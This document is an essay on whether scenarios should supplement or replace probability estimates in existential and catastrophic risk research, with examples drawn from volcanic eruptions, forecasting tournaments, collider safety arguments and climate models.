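# Scenarios instead of probabilities in reasoning about existential and catastrophic risk

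## What do catastrophic risk, possibility and scenario mean here?

Research on global catastrophic and existential risk concerns events that could harm people across the whole planet or end humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of this research tries to estimate how probable each event is. Some philosophers and risk researchers doubt that anyone can do this well for events that have never happened. They want researchers, instead or in addition, to describe the ways a catastrophe could come about, establish which of these are real possibilities, and work out what the early signs of each would be. Such a description is called a scenario. It sets out a course of events that could lead to a given outcome, without claiming that those events will happen.

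### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. This definition follows Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject. It does not specify how much harm counts as serious. The review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that the term has no single precise definition.

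Existential risks are the most severe catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss of potential must be permanent, Bostrom would class a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as an "endurable" risk, one from which humanity could eventually recover. He did not mean that anyone should find such a risk acceptable.

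Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction can count. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into an equally intelligent and sentient successor, the species would be gone, but nothing terrible need have happened. Extinction also leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence, permanent totalitarian control of the world, or a climate that can feed only a fraction of today's population for the rest of human history.

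Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that the broader definition, based on loss of value, ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. The philosopher of science Adrian Currie avoids this problem with a much looser definition. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he defines an existential risk as a threat to a thing's existence, so a person takes one by crossing the road and the species takes one by amassing nuclear weapons. He admits that this usage is idiosyncratic, but he thinks it helps to distinguish catastrophic risks, which are measured by their size in lives or money, from existential risks, which are defined by what might cease to exist.

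This report uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is the usual one, but the definition creates a difficulty for scenario writers. Greaves points out that an observer living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. A scenario can describe the takeover step by step, but whether the result counts as existential depends on what happens over later centuries, which the scenario does not cover.

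### Three readings of probability, and Knight's distinction

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may not mean the same thing by "probability". It can mean a frequency, which is how often a type of event has occurred in a long series of observations. It can also mean an objective chance, which is a feature of the physical set-up, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die will show a six. Or it can mean a credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person's credence before seeing the evidence is called a prior, and Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it. The new credence in a hypothesis equals the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

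The readings can give different probabilities for the same event. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) imagines an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that it holds both colours, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. If they have to bet, the first must treat red and black as equally likely, while the second puts the probability of red at three quarters. The first man's credence is reasonable given what he knows, yet in a sense the chance of red is "really" three quarters and he doesn't know it. He could find out by repeatedly drawing a ball, putting it back and counting how often he gets red.

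Human extinction can't be observed repeatedly to measure how often it occurs. Largely for this reason, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, credences dominate the field, while frequencies are more common in public health. They add that the choice of prior matters far more here than in most sciences, because there is so little evidence to correct it.

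Knight's purpose was to sort situations by the grounds they offer for a probability. With dice, one can calculate it from general principles. With fires, an insurer can group similar buildings and count how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has neither resource, since the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few others like it to tabulate. Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his vocabulary most existential risks are not risks at all. (The rest of the literature uses "risk" in the ordinary loose way, and so does everything below.)

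Knight saw gradations between the insurer's case and the unique judgement rather than a sharp line, which his admirers sometimes overlook. He thought there is probably always some basis of comparison. He also insisted that the manufacturer judges how likely his own estimate is to be right, and acts on that judgement. Both defenders and opponents of credences can therefore quote him.

A more recent term, deep uncertainty, covers more than missing probabilities. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2024), from the United Nations body that assesses climate research, applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects the driving forces, the probability distributions, or the value of the outcomes. Writers on catastrophe usually add uncertainty about the outcome space, the list of possible outcomes, which Knight's first gambler knew because the balls were red or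 black. *What are the odds?* (2025), an article on existential risk from AI, argues that any estimate in that area suffers from "state-space uncertainty", roughly doubt about whether the list of possible states of the world is complete, and from "option uncertainty", doubt about what a given action would cause.

### One eruption, four questions

Suppose that a volcanic eruption on the largest known scale throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma and causes harvests to fail around the world. People can make several kinds of statement about such an event, but in everyday speech they don't distinguish between these kinds.

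Climate scientists use "prediction" and "forecast" interchangeably. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, which California's utilities regulator (the CPUC) compiled from IPCC definitions, describes a prediction or forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop from a particular starting state, usually in terms of probability. Seismologists often distinguish the two, calling "this volcano will erupt before 2050" a prediction and "there is a one per cent chance that it will" a forecast. Both are claims about the actual future.

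A projection is a conditional claim. For example, if an eruption puts a certain amount of sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and the resulting particles are a certain size, a model yields a certain amount of cooling. The person making the projection need not believe that the condition will ever hold.

A scenario is a story that connects conditions to their consequences. For example, an eruption in Indonesia in April brings two cold summers, the large grain exporters close their borders, and importing countries run short in the second winter. The IPCC asks that a scenario be plausible, coherent and internally consistent, and says that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A critic could refute the eruption scenario only by showing that one of its steps cannot occur or that two of its parts cannot occur together, not by showing that it is unlikely.

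This case shows how much a probability leaves out. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* cites forecasts that put the chance of a large climate-changing eruption over the century at more than 10%. That class includes eruptions far smaller than the one imagined here; the paper's example is one on the scale of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815. Estimates for super-eruptions are disputed. Beard and colleagues report that the estimate existential risk researchers cite most widely is higher than most others, and that volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic.

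Whether a scenario could happen is a question for a different sort of evidence. Earlier studies put the cooling after a super-eruption anywhere between 2 and 8 °C, according to State of the Planet (2024), the news site of Columbia University's climate school. In *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to the unknown size of the sulphate particles these eruptions would create. They ran a climate model over a range of particle sizes and found that the cooling would probably not exceed 1.5 °C for even the most powerful eruptions. If this result holds, it rules out the most extreme versions of the scenario, though it has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Milder versions remain possible and may still do serious harm. Tambora cooled the planet by less than 1.5 °C, and crops failed in parts of Europe and North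 America the following year.

Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* describes how particles from an eruption block sunlight in the upper atmosphere, making growing seasons colder and drier and reducing yields. A poor harvest alone is not a global catastrophe. Beard and colleagues note that global catastrophes tend to combine a triggering event, a systemic collapse that spreads the damage, and a failure to take adequate steps against it. After an eruption, the damage would spread through trade, as exporters hold back grain or supplies of fertiliser and fuel break down. People could intervene at each of these steps, but they could not identify the steps from a probability of 10% alone.

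The first signs would probably be earthquakes, swelling ground and changes in the gas the volcano gives off, though these also occur without an eruption. After the eruption, instruments could measure the sulphur and the size of the particles well before the first harvest was due. According to McGraw and colleagues, particle size largely determines how severe the cooling will be, so measuring it would help distinguish a mild scenario from a severe one while there was still time to ration grain or change what farmers plant.

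*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), a paper on quantitative risk management, proposes a formal way to keep the first two questions apart. Alongside a risk's probability, it records a "modal status", which shows, among other things, whether any part of the evidence leaves the risk open, even when its probability is low. A high probability can also turn out to be fragile if the claim behind it fails under small changes in the assumptions.

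### Possibility and modal understanding

Philosophers use "modal" for whatever concerns what could be or must be the case, as opposed to what is. Two senses of "could" matter for catastrophes. An outcome is epistemically possible if it could be the case as far as we know, though philosophers differ on the exact test. It is objectively possible if the world allows it, whether or not anyone knows. In the volcanic example, a cooling of 8 °C was epistemically possible before anyone examined the particles closely. If the physics of sulphate does cap the cooling near 1.5 °C, then 8 °C was never objectively possible, and the researchers who took it seriously were missing a fact but made no mistake in reasoning. It is more worrying when an outcome is objectively possible but nobody has thought of it.

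Knowing only that an outcome is possible gives a planner little guidance. Someone who knew only that a volcano could cause famine would have little idea what to store or what to watch. Scenario work aims for modal understanding, which here means a grasp of which outcomes could come about, by which routes and under which conditions, and how they bear on one another. This working definition leaves open how anyone acquires such a grasp and how to distinguish it from vivid imagination.

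### Where scenario thinking came from

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" from film and theatre into military planning. He was a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and he wrote out in detail how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so there were no past cases to count. Around 1970, Pierre Wack and his colleagues took the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Before the oil crisis of October 1973, they gave managers accounts of a future in which producing countries held back supply and the price of oil jumped. Wack later said the main task was to change how managers saw their world, and that accurate forecasting was secondary.

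Planners in this tradition have often declined to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Britain's National Grid, for example, assigns none to its energy scenarios (*The Scenario Culture*, 2019).

The study of existential risk has involved scenarios from the start, at least in name, since the subtitle of Bostrom's 2002 paper includes the phrase "Human Extinction Scenarios". Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, the date given in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was founded in 2011 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In 2018 Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh described several borrowed methods as promising for the field: horizon scanning, a systematic search for emerging issues; the Delphi technique, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds after seeing one another's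 answers; and games.

The study of existential risk has borrowed unevenly from other fields. According to Beard and Torres, it began with transhumanist hopes and fears about technology, was then influenced by longtermism (an ethical view concerned with creating the most value possible over the long run), and drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy only in a third wave. Cooke, writing for effective altruists and forecasters, complains that these communities still think about risk in idiosyncratic ways and overlook what futures studies and disaster research offer.

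### The argument in four steps

The case for scenarios draws on writers who were often arguing about something narrower. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Estimates of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe are unreliable.
2. People can still know that certain catastrophes are possible, and by which routes.
3. Knowledge of these possibilities can guide action without probabilities for them.
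4. Observable signs can show which possibility is coming true, early enough to matter.

Two papers that still use quantitative methods support the claim about estimates. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If the result is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw in the argument is far greater, the result is suspect. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of advanced AI cannot fill in the list of possible large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities, and that the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience makes this problem worse. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, then combining that work with quantitative analysis.

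The volcanic case suggests that people can know possibilities where they cannot know probabilities, since McGraw and colleagues learned something about the limits of cooling but nothing about the frequency of eruptions. Currie adds a precedent from geology and palaeontology, where researchers use story-telling and scenario-building to get more out of limited evidence. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* holds that, for the most severe risks, merely being unable to rule out an outcome may justify precaution. Beard and colleagues object that governments and funders have to decide which danger to address first, and must sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. They argue that these decisions require numbers as well as a range of possible futures.

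Warning signs are the most uneven part of the argument. A volcano may rumble for months before it erupts, but a new technology may fail in a way that nobody has thought to watch for. The greater problem is in distrusting probability estimates while trusting judgements about what is possible. Both concern events without precedent, and the ignorance that makes the estimates unreliable could equally affect the judgements, so showing that the estimates are bad doesn't by itself justify using scenarios.

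## How far can estimated probabilities of catastrophe be trusted?

The case for scenarios begins with distrust of probability estimates, but the basis for these estimates varies widely, from thousands of observations to one person's judgement. The same list can include estimates for asteroid impacts and for extinction by artificial intelligence, although people reached them by quite different methods.

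### How researchers arrive at a number

Beard and colleagues collected 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and examined the methods behind them. The simplest method is to count how often a recurring event, such as a volcanic eruption or solar storm, has happened and convert that frequency into a yearly probability. If only smaller events of the same type have happened, researchers fit a curve to those and extend it to larger ones.

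In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimated the probability that terrorism causes human extinction in the next 50 years. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls in a straight line as that number rises. titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a probability of three in a billion. But the recorded death tolls span only about three orders of magnitude (powers of ten), and the line would have to stay straight for another seven. If the slope were steeper by 0.5 over that stretch, the probability would be about 3,000 times smaller, and in the data the slope varied between 1.5 and 3. titotal advises against taking the result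 very seriously, even though terrorism has unusually good records.

If a disaster had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be alive to count it, so such disasters may look rarer in the historical record than they are. Short records can also miss events by chance. For example, an impact with a yearly probability of 0.4% has roughly a two-in-three chance of not occurring in a given century. Beard and colleagues describe counting near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth, as a partial remedy.

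Researchers often estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by multiplying the probabilities of steps that have happened before. To estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that alter influenza viruses, they multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that containment then fails. Two groups applied this model to the same risk and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

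Steps may also depend on one another. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Safety engineers use a more careful version of the method, the fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bayesian networks add the dependencies between steps. Both methods can show where an intervention would break the chain even if the probabilities are poor, but they can't include a route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

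Large scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, score best for rigour in the review. However, their makers did not design them to study catastrophes. A catastrophic result therefore appears as an outlier, and researchers dispute whether it is a warning or a fault in the model.

Arguments at the opposite extreme use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. That person is unlikely to be among the first 5%, so the total is unlikely to exceed twenty times the number born so far. One version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, while another gives a chance below 2.5% within 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues think these arguments have some use in setting a prior, but little use beyond that.

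About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. Averaging opinions cancels independent errors, but members of a close-knit field tend to share errors. Averages can also be inconsistent with each other. Multiplying the median probability of superintelligence by the median probability that it would cause extinction may give a substantially different result from the median estimate of the probability of both. Some methods give more weight to experts who have predicted well before, but this is hard to do for extinction because nobody has ever predicted one correctly.

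Structured methods such as the Delphi technique do better. In an exercise by David Manheim, which the review describes, working through a scenario first improved experts' estimates. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many denied that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now gave the reason that public health measures would always suffice.

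The reviewers rated the methods informally. In the table, "uncertainty" means how well a method handles uncertainty, and "accessibility" means how easily a small research group can use it.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
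| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method of estimating these probabilities does well on everything, and the easy methods are mostly weak. Beard and colleagues still want researchers to quantify the risks, but they complain that people in the field keep repeating poor estimates where better ones exist, and that authors often fail to state their uncertainty even when doing so would take little effort.

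### Estimates hazard by hazard

Estimated probabilities for natural hazards are low and comparatively well supported by evidence. *Extinction of the human species*, a review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a chance of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across strikes in the coming century. The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that all natural hazards together carry a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. But estimates of the frequency of eruptions like that of Toba, 74,000 years ago, range from once in 60,000 years to once in six million. The fossil record of *Homo* is also not evidence of how a civilisation that depends on global trade would cope.

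Hazards that people create are harder to estimate. For engineered pandemics, one pair of researchers calls the risk of extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. For nuclear war, the review gives no probability of extinction, and scientists disagree about the consequences. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, while another expects much less soot and milder effects. Ord's estimate for AI is 1 in 10. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

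Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. A 2008 survey of experts produced an estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. Both figures are subjective and came from the same small research community, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Ord offers his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

Rough probability estimates may be enough for some purposes. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) distinguishes between predicting an event, which requires accuracy, and setting priorities, which may require only a ranking. If Ord's figure for AI were a thousand times too high, it would still exceed the figure for an asteroid impact. But people's estimates for AI differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

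### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to improve on such judgements was a 2022 forecasting tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in areas such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events over short periods. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

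The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. titotal found answers from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion for the chance of extinction by AI within a few years.

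A side experiment with members of the public gave a stronger reason to distrust the numbers. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Specialists may be less suggestible, but nobody has shown how much less.

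In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI. It brought together eleven "skeptics", most of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists. Their median estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of about 250. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, a factor of about 32. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that extend beyond AI.

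Some of the original tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat either of two crude rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extrapolating current trends.

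Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had put the probability of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and specialists 24.6%. This is some reason to prefer the specialists on the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to prefer them on extinction, which also depends on what capable systems would do and how people would respond. Accuracy also did not help to settle the long-run dispute, because participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the rest.

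### When the argument behind a number fails

Ord and colleagues put their warning about flawed arguments, which matters most for very small estimates, into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the report's figure.

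It is not pessimistic to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because, although the theory was sound, their model left out a reaction involving one isotope of lithium.

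The formula needs P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, which hardly anyone has a good way to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, and they also allow that their own method may be wrong. Even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. They recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments, so that it loses its support only if all of them fail.

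The same doubts barely change a large estimate, reducing a 10% risk to 9.99%. Even if the argument for 10% had only a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk otherwise were one in a thousand, the total would be about 5%. So while the formula is a good reason to distrust an assurance that a risk is one in a billion, it is a poor reason to dismiss Ord's estimate of one in ten.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) distinguishes an estimate of a risk from an upper bound, which gives only a value that the risk does not exceed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create a particle that would convert the Earth into "strange matter". One group of physicists argued that the probability over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, because stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Kent multiplied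 this by the world population of six billion and got an upper bound of 120 expected deaths. The true risk might be zero, as accepted theory implied. But someone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were exactly that high, and Kent thought that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

Later summaries can easily mistake bounds on a probability for estimates of it. *Extinction of the human species* gives a range of "probabilities of catastrophe" for this collider, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 million, but these are the bounds that Kent discusses. Kent also examines a claim by Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated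 figure was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced that figure.

The collider case also shows that a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean there is a danger. The argument had about thirty steps and left out the fact that observers can exist only where planets have survived. Two researchers corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their upper bound on the risk was lower than the original.

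### Estimates without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader argument against using AI extinction estimates in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from similar past cases, which is how insurers assess drivers, but nothing in the past resembles the loss of control over superintelligent AI. The second is deduction from a reliable theory. Estimates of asteroid risk combine these two methods, because physicists can extend the observed frequency of small impacts to large ones and calculate how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves the third method, subjective probability, which they regard as a guess.

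A good record does not by itself show that a forecaster's estimates of very small probabilities can be trusted. In one thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event, while forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and there by less than a percentage point. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, F's average advantage is of order ε², where ε is G's floor of 0.01. Chance differences between their average scores shrink only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to tell the two apart. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a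 trillion. A forecaster who routinely reports one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks can therefore have an excellent record.

This is a strong result, and it applies to any rare catastrophe. It shows that exaggeration would go undetected, but not that forecasters exaggerate. To argue that they do, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on less formal evidence, such as the tendency of people who worry about AI to enter the field. They acknowledge that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside on the political principle that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

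They are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, where forecasters can build up a record of success. The tournament's results are discouraging even there. They had also written that if one trusts either group's extinction estimates, it should be the forecasting experts' and not the AI experts', but the AI experts have since done better on the AI questions.

A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or, as the essay suggests, likely to increase the danger. Governments should then look for policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Rowe and Beard make a similar point about nuclear war. One study put the yearly probability of an accidental war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Being unable to rule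 out a probability as high as 7% a year is a reason to give the risk more attention, though officials may dismiss so wide a range as ignorance.

Ignorance about a risk is not evidence that the risk is high. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about the Yellowstone volcano gives, out of modesty, a 5% chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty leads him to overestimate the risk by a factor of about 700.

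Some defenders of numerical estimates concede that the estimates are rough but use them anyway. titotal illustrates their argument with the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and giving an estimate brings that knowledge into the discussion. Explicit numbers are also easier to criticize. If an official calls a risk "serious", a critic cannot tell whether that means 1% or 30%, but if the official says 10% and gives the steps behind the estimate, the critic can dispute a step and work out how much the answer changes.

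The argument works better for estimating Tanzania's population than for estimating the probability of extinction. As titotal observes, common sense limits how wrong a guess about a population can be, whereas a probability of extinction can be wrong by any number of orders of magnitude. Estimates can also lose their meaning in politics. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Critics benefit mostly from seeing the steps behind an estimate, and many published estimates leave those out. Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical, also ask forecasters to publish their reasoning.

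### What agreement between climate models can show

The philosopher Katzav (2025) argues in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that the probabilities drawn from the most advanced climate models are often unreliable, to an extent that nobody can quantify. He reaches this conclusion about a field whose probabilities ought to be comparatively reliable, since it has physical theory, long records and large computer models.

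Climate scientists usually combine the results of models from different research centres. They take the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty, and treat a result as more probable when more models produce it. But each centre tries to build the best model it can, and nobody chooses the set of models to cover the full range of possibilities. The models also share assumptions, so they may produce the same result because they contain the same mistake.

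Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. Around 2010, the leading models could produce a collapse in the twenty-first century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. The models were evidently too stable, but scientists had neither a theory nor enough observations to work out how much this distorted the predictions. For most quantities, scientists rely mainly on the models themselves to judge what a model's error implies. Counting the models that predicted a collapse would therefore have given a number that reflected their shared flaw.

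The philosopher Corey Dethier objected in 2023 to earlier versions of this argument. According to Katzav, Dethier argues that all models simplify, and that this alone does not make them unreliable. Since climate models have many successes, he says, critics must show case by case why a particular probability deserves distrust. Dethier also recommends treating the real climate as another draw from the same population as the models. We could then learn something about extremes from the tails of a curve fitted to the models' results. He thinks those who prefer possibilities to probabilities have nothing to offer on extremes.

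Katzav accepts that a simplified model can be reliable, as do Ord and colleagues, who note that Newtonian mechanics is false in detail but adequate for many purposes. But he objects that scientists often cannot tell what a model's successes imply about its other predictions. If a model simulates twentieth-century warming well but ocean currents badly, its success with warming is little reason to trust what it predicts about the currents. And if all the models share a bias, the real climate cannot be treated as a random draw from the same population as their simulations. Katzav's argument seems stronger than Dethier's on the Atlantic circulation. Dethier's demand for case-by-case argument is still reasonable for quantities that the models represent well, although Katzav answers that natural variability, which the models also handle imperfectly, affects most of the predictions people care about.

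The IPCC has since changed its methods. Its fifth assessment lowered its confidence in model results, treating a range that covered 90% of them as only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. The sixth assessment stopped weighting all models equally and gave less weight to those that overestimated warming in recent decades. It estimated climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from several kinds of evidence, including temperature records, studies of physical feedbacks and data on ancient climates. This approach is close to the use of independent arguments that Ord and colleagues recommend, and it narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

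Katzav thinks these are real improvements but that they leave the main problem in place. Changing the weights cannot remove a flaw that every model shares, and it seems unwise to play down extreme results when the worry is that the models explore extremes too little. He also argues that even the combined evidence on sensitivity might fit hypotheses no one has proposed yet. This objection is weaker than his point about ocean currents, since one could raise it against almost any scientific inference, including inferences about what is possible.

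He also compares two low probabilities. It is reasonable to give a low probability to a super-eruption before 2100, because such eruptions are known to be infrequent. Tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might also collapse under their own weight and add substantially to sea level by 2100, but the evidence is so thin and conflicting that scientists do not yet know whether this can happen on that timescale. Giving the collapse a low probability too would hide the difference between an event known to be rare and one that is poorly understood. The IPCC partly addresses this problem by reporting its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. For sea level, its sixth assessment went further, giving a likely range for the processes its models represented and describing the collapse of the ice in separate scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

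## What kind of science do unprecedented catastrophes call for?

If probability estimates are poor because the events have no precedent, better statistics can improve them only to a limited extent. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie concludes that science is not organised in a way that suits the study of such events. Funding, peer review and the job market reward small, safe steps, whereas he thinks that studying existential risk requires researchers to try ideas far from what they already believe.

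### What makes these risks hard to study

Currie begins with a field's "epistemic situation", by which he means the obstacles to gaining knowledge and the resources researchers have for overcoming them. For example, biologists can repeat detailed experiments on fruit flies as often as they like, but researchers who test drugs on people cannot, partly for ethical reasons, so they rely on randomised trials.

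The events studied in existential risk research are often unique, whereas scientists normally want several examples before building a model. Currie takes some reassurance about natural hazards from humanity's long survival, but points out that humans have no such record with new technologies. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in the argument from past survival and thinks natural risks may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found.

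The systems involved are also what Currie and Kirsten Walsh call "wild", meaning high in interference and noise. Interference is high when the parts of a system depend on one another so much that researchers can't tell what each part does by itself. Noise is high when erratic shocks from outside keep disturbing the system. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which he expects would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any one time, knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. Expertise in solar physics would be little help in working out how catastrophic the flare would be overall, because that depends on how it would affect trade, transport, health care, communications and politics, and on how trouble in one would change the others.

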